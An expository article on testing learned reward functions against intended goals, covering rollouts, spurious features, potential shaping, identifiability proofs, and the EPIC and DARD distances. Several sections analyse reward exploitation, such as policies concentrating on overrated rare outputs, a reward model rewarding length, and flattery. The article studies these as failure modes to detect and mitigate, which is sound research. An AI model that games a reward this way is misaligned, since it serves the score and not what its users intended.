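# Testing whether a learned reward matches what was intended, by changing the environment rather than by watching a policy succeed

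## Learned rewards and why a successful policy does not vouch for them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system improves by trial and error, using a number called the reward to measure how good each step was. In a video game, the reward can be the points scored. For driving a car or giving useful advice, nobody knows how to write the formula, so engineers collect human judgements or demonstrations, train a function (usually a neural network) to agree with them, and then train the acting system to score as high as it can on that function. The function is called a learned reward, or reward model. Language models are routinely trained this way. For example, the final training stage in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses 75,815 prompts and gets all its rewards from a publicly available reward model.

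People usually take a learned reward to be sound if a system trained on it behaves well. This evidence is weaker than it looks, as even a very small environment can show.

### A robot and three rooms

A delivery robot leaves its charging dock, rolls into a corridor and then enters room A, B or C, where the run ends. The dock, the corridor and the rooms are *states*. Rolling forward and turning into a room are *actions*. A state, an action and the next state together form a *transition*. The *transition dynamics* are the rule that determines which state follows a given state and action. The next state can be partly random, as when a wheel slips. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions.

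A reward assigns a number to every transition. Suppose the user likes A best, then B, then C. The *true reward*, the function that expresses what the user intended, might then be 10 for entering A, 5 for B, 0 for C, and 0 for leaving the dock. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ for each step:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a run to A returns 9, a run to B returns 4.5 and a run to C returns 0. *Regret* is the true return lost by following one policy instead of a better one, so a robot that goes to B when it could have gone to A has a regret of 4.5.

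### Fitting a reward to what people choose or do

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of film clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and asked which clip was better. Write r₁ for the sum of the predicted rewards over the first clip and r₂ for the second. The model's predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

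P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which each item has a hidden strength and wins with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths combined. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, much as a gap in Elo points predicts the result of a chess game. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same formula for language models, with two answers to a prompt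 in place of the clips.

Comparisons constrain the reward only where someone made them. Suppose raters compared room A with room B and room A with room C equally often, always chose A, and never compared B with C. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for A, B and C would then fit their choices exactly as well as rewards of 10, 0 and 5.

Reward functions of the same kind can also be learned from demonstrations. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out the problem of finding a reward for which some presumably optimal behaviour is optimal. Many rewards fit (a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal), so each later method needs a rule for choosing among them. Gleave and Toyer (2022) derive a popular method in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It assumes the demonstrator seeks a high return plus a bonus for varying their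 actions, so it can attribute mistakes to chance. It then adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it meets the relevant features of the environment as often as the demonstrator did. Gleave and Toyer point out that some of the rewards that fit the demonstrations never lead to different best policies. Others do lead to different ones, perhaps only in states that no demonstration entered.

### The rollout method and its two errors

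In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call the common way of judging a learned reward the "rollout method". It consists of training a policy on the reward and examining the policy's runs, or rollouts. They describe two ways this method can give a wrong verdict.

Judging a reward by the policy it produces can lead to rejecting a good reward. If the training algorithm gets stuck on a poor policy, the robot will perform badly in the corridor however well the reward matches the user's wishes, and the runs alone do not show whether the reward or the algorithm failed. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with language models. The experiment took a high-quality reward model as the true reward and compressed its scores into a narrower range without changing their order. The compressed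 version ranked every pair of answers correctly, but it gave similar scores to the answers the language model was likely to produce, with a variance of only 0.111. Five ordinary reward models ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of such pairs correctly, but their variances were between 0.314 and 0.630. Over six passes through the prompts, training on the perfect ranking raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did, because a policy changes slowly when its probable outputs receive nearly equal scores. Anyone who judged the reward models by the resulting policies at that point would have underrated the perfectly accurate one. Longer training can reverse the order, since the true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may then fall.

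The rollout method can also pass a bad reward, which is the more dangerous error because nothing looks wrong. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. In the robot's building, the learned rewards could be 10 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C. The robot goes to A and earns a true return of 9, with zero regret. Watching more runs would not reveal the error, because a policy that always goes to A never makes the transitions on which the two rewards disagree. If someone then locks room A, the robot, still maximizing the learned reward, goes to C and earns a true return of 0, where B would have given 4.5.

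Gleave and colleagues also compare two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a 3-by-3 grid. When every move succeeds, both have the same best policy. When the floor is slippery enough, the best policy under Cliff shifts from the middle row to the top row, where it incurs a penalty of 1 but stays clear of a drop with a penalty of 4. A user who meant Cliff and got Path could not discover the mistake by watching the best policy run on a floor that isn't slippery.

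### Spurious features

A misfitted reward often goes wrong in a more specific way than a swapped preference. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, imagine a system that learns a reward by observing a human driver. A dashboard light turns on whenever the driver brakes. The learned reward is positive for braking when the light is on, although the driver brakes because of the traffic and the light only follows. The light is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it correlates with the true reward in the training data but does not cause it. A car trained on such a reward would probably be unsafe.

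The example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which used it for networks that copy a driver's actions directly, with no reward in between. The paper also cites evidence that a model can do better on data held back from training and still drive worse. In driving experiments in a video game, one network saw the car's recent path and another did not. The network that saw the path predicted the expert's held-back actions better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but had almost twice as many collisions. Held-back data can miss this kind of error because they come from the same driver in the same car, so the light and the braking still occur together in them.

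Reward models for language face the same difficulty because, as Razin and colleagues note, developers mostly grade them by their accuracy on ranked pairs of answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trained one language model against reward models of several sizes, found that a reward model with a higher score on the benchmark RewardBench did not necessarily produce a better language model. When trained against the smallest reward model (7 billion parameters), the language model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. With the largest (72 billion), answer length stayed much more stable. The smallest reward model may well have used length as a stand-in for quality, though the training curves alone are not enough to establish that.

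Testing whether a learned reward matches what was intended requires separating things that occurred together in the training data, for example by disconnecting the bulb from the brake or lengthening an answer without improving it. Each of these is a *counterfactual perturbation*, a deliberate change to one aspect of an environment or input, made to see whether the reward responds as intended.

### Different numbers, same goal

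A changed score does not by itself prove a fault, because two rewards can differ at every step and still make the same policies best. Doubling all rewards is the obvious case. *Potential shaping* is the less obvious one. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add to the reward of every transition from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the best policies as they were. The reason appears on adding up the extra terms, with their discounts, along a run through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

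[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The starting state does not depend on the policy. In a run that never ends, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out. All policies therefore gain or lose the same constant, and their ranking does not change.

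If the dock has a potential of 2, the corridor 6 and the rooms 0, leaving the dock now earns 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4, and entering any room earns 6 less than before.

| Room | Original reward for entering | Shaped reward for entering | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 5 | −1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 0 | −6 | 0 | −2 |

Entering B has gone from a gain to a loss, yet each return has dropped by exactly 2, the potential of the dock. The zeros for the rooms matter because the potential of every final state must be zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states this condition, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) build it into their definition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If room C had a potential of 12, a run to C would return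 7.72 and beat a run to A. Single steps round a loop can carry a positive shaping reward, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but no policy can raise its return by going round the loop.

The sum does not depend on which state follows which, so the shaped and original rewards agree on the best policies in every building, whichever doors are locked. The orderings A-B-C and A-C-B agree on the best choice only while A is open. Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from positive rescaling, potential shaping is the only change of reward guaranteed to preserve the best policies without further assumptions about the environment. A fair comparison of two rewards has to ignore differences due to shaping or positive rescaling and detect all others.

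### Three tests that sound alike

Suppose an engineer suspects that the reward model is responding to the dashboard light. She can edit the input by painting the light out of a single camera image, then feed the image to the model and read the score. This takes almost no computing and isolates one feature. She isn't limited to images a real camera could take, but the model may react to an unrealistic image rather than to the missing light.

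Or she can disconnect the bulb in the simulator, have the same driver take the car out again, and score the new transitions. The changed environment really produces these transitions, so they include side effects that a retoucher would have missed. But she still gets only a set of scores. If they shift, the learned reward depends on something the edit touched, but the shift could be harmless, as potential shaping is.

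To find out whether behaviour suffers, she needs a further experiment in which she disconnects the bulb, trains a new policy on the learned reward in the altered simulator and measures how well it drives. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant, and a policy trained on their learned reward found a new, crawling gait. That result is evidence for the reward that good walking on four legs could not provide. But retraining brings back the rollout method's first error, since the new policy may fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. It also exposes only flaws that affect behaviour under the chosen edit, so the swap of B and C shows up when room A is locked but not when it is repainted.

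Michaud and colleagues ran all three tests on small grid puzzles and Atari games. They found that a learned reward's outputs can change drastically in an altered environment even when a policy trained there still does well. Readers therefore learn little from a report that a reward "failed under perturbation" unless they know which test it failed.

### What to ask of a method

Tests of a learned reward differ in whether they need the true reward, whether they look beyond the training data, whether they identify the faulty feature, and how much computing, human judgement and access to an alterable environment they require. Rollouts do not need the true reward if a person can tell good behaviour from bad by watching, whereas a distance between reward functions, such as EPIC, needs the true reward or a trusted stand-in to show that a learned reward is right. Gleave and colleagues caution that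 any method that treats the reward as a black box can make predictions only about the transitions it visits, and a competent policy visits few transitions. A crash shows that something is wrong with the car, the training or the reward, but does not identify the dashboard light as the faulty feature. The rollout method also requires a full training run for each combination of reward and environment, and its results hold only for the environments tested.

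## Proofs about what fixed data leaves open and what new environments reveal

Like a successful policy, a small error on judgements held back from training does little to guarantee that a learned reward matches what was intended, even if the developer collects many judgements. Mathematical results show that a reward with a tiny average error can still lead a policy to lose all of the intended reward, and that even unlimited demonstrations from one environment fit many different rewards. Watching the same demonstrator in a second environment can remove most of that ambiguity.

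### A small average error can cost everything

Suppose a policy chooses a single action and receives its reward. One rare action makes up 0.1 per cent of the data. Its true reward is 0, but its learned reward is 2. Every other action has a true and learned reward of 1. The average error is only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, but a policy that maximises the learned reward always takes the rare action and earns 0, when any other action would earn 1. The average error would be just as small on held-back data from the same source, and a sample of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of not containing the rare action.

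The average weights each error by how often the action occurs in the data, whereas the policy meets the error as often as it takes the action. A coverage coefficient measures the mismatch. If the data contain action a with probability D(a) and the policy takes it with probability π(a), the coefficient is

C = Σ π(a)² / D(a),

and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

average error under the policy ≤ √(C × mean squared error on the data).

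For the policy that always takes the rare action, C is 1/0.001 = 1,000. The mean squared error is 0.001 × 2² = 0.004, so the bound is √(1,000 × 0.004) = 2, which equals this policy's actual error. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes a coefficient of this kind as an amplification factor on the reward model's error. If the policy does something that never appears in the data, C is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error.

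A data set is safe if it contains every action often enough relative to the learned reward's average error. Let p be the smallest probability of any action in the data. A policy that picks the action with the highest learned reward then loses at most the average error divided by p, because it can lose only by overrating its choice or underrating the best action, and both errors enter the average with a weight of at least p. In the example this bound is 0.002/0.001 = 2, which gives no protection. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require an average error of 0.0001 or less. Any data set that includes every action is therefore safe if the error is small enough, but no nonzero error is small enough for every data set, because an action can be so rare that a large error on it barely changes the average. For a language model, p is practically zero because the model can write so many different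 answers.

The data need to cover only one good policy, rather than every policy, if the training method is pessimistic, meaning that it marks down whatever the data support poorly. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) constructs a problem with four actions in which a policy that simply maximises the fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 however many comparisons people supply, whereas the loss of a pessimistic version shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proves a guarantee for a reward model trained to be pessimistic, assuming that the true reward is one of the functions the model can represent. But Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that any method, pessimistic or not, that chooses answers using an imperfect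 reward model has cases in which it loses at least ¼√(C × mean squared error). Here C measures how well the original language model covers the good policy used for comparison.

### Optimising less, or labelling elsewhere

Developers usually limit the damage by penalising a language model for moving away from its original behaviour. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse the idealised result, in which each output's final probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(β × learned reward), where β is the strength of optimisation. If the policy in the example initially chooses actions as often as they occur in the data, the rare action's final probability is 13 per cent at β = 5, 50 per cent at β = 6.9 and 96 per cent at β = 10. The penalty works only when β is below a threshold that depends on how rare and how overrated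 the action is, neither of which the developer knows.

Choosing the best of N sampled answers has the same weakness. The chance that the samples include the rare action rises from 1 per cent with ten samples to 63 per cent with 1,000. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy with one reward model rose and then fell as N increased.

Extra human labels help if they cover the outputs that the reward gets wrong. Dandapanthula and colleagues consider a model with several bad outputs that the reward overrates, where a label corrects the reward only for the output labelled. If there are 100 bad outputs with a combined probability of 0.1 per cent, their bounds imply that about 71,000 labels on ordinary samples would still, with 95 per cent probability, leave enough errors for a strongly optimised policy to concentrate on. About 1,500 labels suffice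 if the samples come from an "envelope", a distribution that favours outputs that training could make likely under some plausible correction of the reward. In their experiments on clinical notes and on flattery by language models, labels on envelope samples reduced the exploitation of reward errors where labels on ordinary samples did not. The method assumes that the true reward lies within a set distance of the current one, which developers usually cannot verify, as the paper acknowledges.

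### One environment fits many rewards

Even perfect data can leave a reward undetermined. Skalse and colleagues worked out what remains undetermined after infinitely many observations. If people compare all possible pairs of clips, including fragments of runs, and make mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, their comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The mistakes help because their frequency shows how much better one clip is than another, while error-free comparisons show only which is better.

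Demonstrations leave more of the reward undetermined. Suppose the delivery robot's wheel slips, so that when it aims for room A it enters A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent of the time. The true rewards of 10 and 5 average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. A learned reward of 4 for reaching A and 29 for slipping into B also averages 9, so no demonstration with the faulty wheel can distinguish the two. Once a mechanic repairs the wheel, aiming for A earns a learned reward of only 4, and the robot goes to B, which earns 5. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever a new environment changes the transition probabilities, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can assign any average value.

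That result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study rewards f(s, a) that depend only on the current state and action, and ambiguity remains there too. They assume that the demonstrator maximises the return plus λ times the entropy, or randomness, of the choices. Write T(s′|s, a) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and V(s) for the highest expected total, bonus included, that the demonstrator can get from s. The value of taking action a in state s is then

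Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′),

and the demonstrator takes that action with probability

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′).

An observer who watches long enough can learn π and T by counting how often each action and each next state occurs. But the observer cannot see V, and Cao and colleagues proved that any function v can take its place, which leaves one number free for each state. Putting v into the last formula gives Q(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The highest total must satisfy V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where the sum is over actions, and the right-hand side equals v(s) because the action probabilities add up to 1. With γ below 1 the equation has only one solution, so v is the highest total and the observed policy is optimal.

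Two rewards that fit the same behaviour differ by w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) for some function w. This difference is potential shaping averaged over the next state. True potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment because it depends on the state the robot actually reaches. But a learned f(s, a) is a fixed table with the old transition probabilities built into it, so the difference may change which policies are best when those probabilities change.

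In this example, a robot uses two buttons to move between a left and a right bay. Its true reward is 1 for each step that starts in the left bay and 0 for each that starts in the right. The alternative reward below uses w = 0 for the left bay, w = 10 for the right and γ = 0.9.

| Bay and button | True reward | Alternative reward | Next bay, original wiring | Next bay, crossed wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
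| Left, button 1 | 1 | 1 | Left | Right |
| Left, button 2 | 1 | −8 | Right | Left |
| Right, button 1 | 0 | 1 | Right | Left |
| Right, button 2 | 0 | 10 | Left | Right |

With the original wiring, both rewards produce the same policy, which favours the left bay. If someone crosses the wires, a robot that maximises the alternative reward leaves the left bay and stays in the right one, where that reward gives it 10 per step. Its true return is 1, but could have been 10.

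### What a second environment settles

The crossed wires also expose the alternative reward. A demonstrator with the true reward still favours the left bay after the change, and the alternative reward cannot explain that. To see how many rewards survive, apply the formula for f to both environments. Since the reward is the same, for every state and action

λ log π₁ + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁V₁(s′) = λ log π₂ + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂V₂(s′).

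The policies are known, so these are linear equations in the unknown values V₁ and V₂. With n states there are 2n unknowns. No behaviour can reveal a constant added to every reward, so at most 2n − 1 of the equations can be independent. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the reward is fixed up to that constant exactly when the matrix made by stacking the blocks

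[I − γ₁T₁ₐ , I − γ₂T₂ₐ]

for all actions a has rank 2n − 1. Here I is the identity matrix, T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and the rank is the number of independent rows. Cao and colleagues had stated an equivalent condition that is harder to check.

For the two bays, the rank must be 3. Suppose there are two solutions. Let x be the gap between their V₁ values in the left bay minus the gap in the right bay, and define y the same way for V₂. Subtracting the equations in pairs gives 0.1x = 1.9y and 1.9x = 0.1y, which only x = y = 0 satisfies. The second environment therefore leaves only the constant undetermined. Changing the discount rate while keeping the original wiring would have had the same result here, because the two buttons lead to different bays. Rolland and colleagues checked 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five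 actions, and all had the required rank of 35.

An experimenter who can design environments freely needs only a few to estimate a reward closely. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume a reward that depends only on the state. They pair the states and let the agent stay or switch to the partner state, which reveals the better state in each pair. Repeating this with the better states finds the best of 1,024 states in ten environments, and ten more find the worst. In every remaining state, the agent chooses between staying and a gamble on the best and worst states. Seven environments, each halving the range of possible odds, locate every reward to within 1 per cent of the full range, for a total of 27 environments. Amin and Singh also simulated mazes of 100 squares in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest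 were worth nothing. With the best method they tried that used a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5.

Rolland and colleagues proved that some ambiguity about the reward remains, however many environments are used, whenever the state includes something that evolves independently of the agent's actions, such as the weather. A bonus for sunny days, for instance, never affects a choice, because no action changes the weather. This ambiguity matters for deployment if the remaining rewards lead to different optimal policies in another environment. Rolland and colleagues also give a rank condition under which a demonstrator in a third environment would add no information about the reward. When it holds, every reward that fits the demonstrators in the first two environments also yields an optimal policy in the third. In a simulated grid with wind, four demonstrators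 under different winds were enough for transfer to other winds, although the reward itself remained undetermined. The condition also helps a tester choose environments, because one that meets it cannot expose a fault in any reward that fits the earlier demonstrators exactly.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves the weights ambiguous if another environment allows contrasts between features that the first does not. In the experiments, a teacher who knew the true reward chose grid environments for the new contrasts they offered. Policies trained on the resulting rewards had zero regret on ten grids not used for teaching, while the same amount of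 feedback spread at random left substantial regret. The informed teacher used fewer grids (an average of 4.3 against 5.2 when giving demonstrations), so its advantage came from which grids it chose.

### How far the assumptions hold for neural reward models

The identification proofs assume that the demonstrator is optimal apart from a known kind of randomness. Rolland and colleagues show that the form of the randomness can vary, but people also make systematic mistakes, and a method that doesn't account for those mistakes will treat them as preferences. The proofs also require f(s, a) to be the same in both environments. If the user cares where the robot ends up, repairing the wheel changes the average reward for aiming at room A, so the requirement fails unless the reward is assigned to the rooms themselves.

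Transition probabilities usually have to be estimated. Rolland and colleagues show that the rank condition still holds under small estimation errors if the matrix satisfies it by a wide enough margin. Two environments that barely differ may satisfy the condition, but Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the observed policies may then produce large errors in the reward.

The negative results depend less on having finitely many states than the positive ones do. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the one-environment ambiguity to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. The rank test, however, needs a matrix with a row for every state and action, which is too large to write down when the states are camera images. When a language model writes a single answer, the next state is the text so far plus the next word or word fragment. There are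 no dynamics to alter, so a tester has to vary the prompts and answers instead.

Finally, the proofs describe all the rewards that fit the data, while training a neural network produces one. The network may avoid the harmful candidates, but the ambiguity results do not establish how often it will. Identification does not guarantee a good network either, because it applies to rewards that fit the behaviour exactly. A network trained on limited data fits only approximately, and it can still overrate an action that almost never appears in the data.

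## Distances between reward functions: EPIC, DARD and STARC

A developer who has a reward learned by a neural network and another she trusts, such as the true reward in a benchmark, can compare the two without training a policy. The result is a distance, a number meant to be small when the two rewards would lead to similar behaviour.

Subtracting one reward from the other does not give a useful distance between them, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out in *STARC* (2023). Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for the delivery robot's rooms A, B and C are far from 1,000, 500 and 0, although both sets describe the same preferences. Rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 are very close to 0, 0.01 and 0.02, although the two sets rank the rooms in opposite orders. Potential shaping is another problem, because it can change every reward without changing which policies are best.

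A useful distance must therefore be zero between rewards that differ only in scale or shaping. Mathematicians call a distance that can be zero between two different objects a *pseudometric*. Like an ordinary distance, it is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so going from one reward to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

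Gleave and colleagues call their distance Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. Its first step converts each reward into a *canonical form*, which is identical for all shaped versions of the same reward:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)].

E stands for an average. S and S′ are states drawn independently from a chosen distribution over states, and A is an action drawn from a chosen distribution over actions. The formula uses only the reward's values, so we can compute it without knowing which potential shaped the reward.

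Suppose a potential Φ has shaped the reward, so that R(s, a, s′) contains the extra amount γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

- The term γE[R(s′, A, S′)] averages over transitions that leave s′. Each of them contains −Φ(s′), so the term contributes −γΦ(s′) and cancels the first part of the extra amount.
- The term −E[R(s, A, S′)] averages over transitions that leave s. It contributes +Φ(s) and cancels the second part.
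- These two averages also bring in multiples of the average potential, which are the same for every transition. The last term, −γE[R(S, A, S′)], removes them, along with any constant added to the reward.

The second step measures how well the two canonical forms agree on a *coverage distribution*, the collection of transitions on which the comparison takes place. If ρ is the Pearson correlation between them, the distance is

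D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

This Pearson distance is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the correlation unchanged, so the distance does not depend on the reward's scale.

A world with two states, X and G, and one action is small enough to work through by hand. The discount is 0.5, and all four transitions have equal weight. The reward is 1 for any transition into G, including from G itself, and 0 otherwise. The shaped version uses a potential of 1 at G and 0 at X.

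| Transition | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| X to G | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| G to X | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| G to G | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The original and shaped rewards have a correlation of 0.832, so the Pearson distance between them is √(0.168/2), or about 0.29. That is a false alarm, since the two rewards are equivalent. To canonicalise the shaped reward for moving from X to G, take the average shaped reward for leaving G, which is −0.25, the average for leaving X, which is 0.75, and the average over all four transitions, which is 0.25. The formula gives

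1.5 + 0.5 × (−0.25) − 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5.

For the original reward, all three averages are 0.5, and the formula gives 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5 as well. The other three transitions also match, so the EPIC distance is 0. A reward of 1 for entering X instead of G would have a canonical form with every sign reversed, and its distance from the original would be 1.

EPIC also distinguishes the rewards Path and Cliff, which have the same best policy on a 3-by-3 grid unless the floor is slippery. Gleave and colleagues computed a distance of 0.27 between them using only transitions from the non-slippery floor.

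### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Let R₁ be the trusted reward and R₂ the learned one. Gleave and colleagues proved that a robot following the best policy for R₂ has a regret, measured by R₁, of at most

16 × K × ‖R₁‖ × D(R₁, R₂) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R₁‖ measures the overall size of R₁'s values. The constant K describes coverage. At no time step may the best policy for either reward make any transition with more than K times the probability that the transition has in the coverage distribution. K resembles the coverage coefficient for policies that choose a single action, except that it uses the largest ratio between the two probabilities instead of an average. If a best policy makes a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and the bound does not apply.

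The bound depends on the transition dynamics only through K, so it also covers environments in which nobody has trained a policy, which a rollout cannot do. However, the bound is very loose. The 3-by-3 grid has nine states and five actions (four moves and staying put). If the coverage distribution gives equal weight to every combination of state, action and next state, K can be as high as 9² × 5 = 405. At the discount of 0.99 that Gleave and colleagues used, the factor multiplying the reward's size and the distance is then 648,000. Leaving out moves that cannot happen on the dry floor reduces K to 45 and the factor to 72,000, but the bound then no longer covers a robot that slips. At a distance of 0.27, both versions of the bound exceed the largest regret possible on the grid.

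The bound is more useful in the limit. As the distance shrinks to zero, so does the regret in every environment whose transitions the coverage distribution includes. Gleave and colleagues extend the result to continuous states for rewards that do not change abruptly between neighbouring transitions.

A large distance does not guarantee harm. If a robot lands in a random room of a building whatever it does, and the reward depends only on the room, all policies earn the same on average and regret is zero, however badly the learned reward ranks the rooms. So no distance between rewards can put a positive lower limit on regret in every environment.

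### DARD: stay close to what can happen

EPIC draws the next state S′ without regard to the state before it, so most of the transitions in its averages may be impossible. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10-by-10 grid. It has at least 10,000 transitions between states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. In larger environments, Gleave and colleagues estimate the averages from samples. By default they draw 32,768 transitions and another 32,768 state-action pairs, then combine them into about a billion reward evaluations, nearly all for transitions that nobody has observed.

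Gleave and colleagues deliberately included impossible transitions in EPIC's comparison, because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment. This does no harm if the reward is a formula that gives sensible values everywhere. But Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues argue in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that a learned reward may not give sensible values on such transitions. In their example, a home robot teleports across a room, and the network's score is likely to be arbitrary because the training data contain nothing like it.

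Gleave and colleagues show that changing the reward of a single transition alters the canonical correction only in proportion to the probability of drawing that action and next state, so one extreme reward would have little effect. But when most of the rewards being averaged are unreliable, there are too few reliable ones to dilute the errors.

Wulfe and colleagues' Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, keeps the Pearson distance and changes the canonical form to

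C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here a model of the dynamics supplies S′, a state that could follow s, and S″, a state that could follow s′. All the potentials still cancel, including those of S′ and S″. This cancellation is algebraic, so two rewards that are equivalent everywhere have a distance of zero even if the model is wrong.

The last term still contains some impossible transitions, since it goes from a successor of s to a successor of s′. For example, suppose a robot on a line can move at most one metre per step. For a transition from the 1-metre mark to the 2-metre mark, S′ can lie anywhere from 0 to 2 metres and S″ anywhere from 1 to 3, so the term can include a three-metre jump. EPIC would include jumps along the whole line. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that such transitions are much closer to physically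 possible ones.

DARD also covers actions that a good policy would avoid. Wulfe and colleagues sample actions densely because a policy in training may try many of them. Giving an arbitrary score to swerving into a ditch is a real fault in a learned reward because a policy can swerve and receive that score, whereas an arbitrary score for teleporting is harmless as long as teleporting stays impossible.

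Errors in the dynamics model can distort the measured distance between rewards that are not equivalent everywhere. If the model generates impossible transitions, two rewards that agree on every possible transition may appear different. The opposite error is more serious for safety. Wulfe and colleagues describe a driving model that never predicts a collision because its training data contain so few. Two rewards that differ only in how they score collisions may then appear equivalent, unless the coverage distribution includes some collisions.

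DARD also loses precision in environments that change slowly, because it compares each transition with its neighbours. If a robot moves only a few millimetres per step, a reward based on distance to the goal is nearly the same for all these transitions, so the subtraction leaves mostly noise from the network.

Skalse and colleagues object that DARD has no proven regret bound and that its canonical form is not in general a shaped version of the original reward. The last term of the canonical form depends jointly on s and s′, so the canonical form may not rank policies as the original reward does. Skalse and colleagues also give an example with three states that follow one another in a fixed loop, whatever the agent does. Two rewards are zero on every step of the loop and differ only on impossible steps, yet the DARD distance between them is positive. This result depends on Skalse and colleagues'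 definition of DARD, which compares the rewards on arbitrary pairs of states. Wulfe and colleagues took their comparison transitions from actual runs, where both rewards in this example would be zero and their correlation would be undefined.

Both EPIC and DARD assume that the tester can ask for the reward of any transition. A tester with only a log of past transitions and their rewards cannot do this, and missing entries distort the averages. Nyanhongo and colleagues simulated 1,000 random shapings of one reward in a world of eight states and computed EPIC's canonical value for a single transition. The value should be the same for every shaping, and it was when the log contained all transitions. Its standard deviation was 2.84 when about a third of the transitions were missing and 7.36 when 77 per cent were missing. They propose a distance with additional terms that rely more on transitions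 that follow one another in the log.

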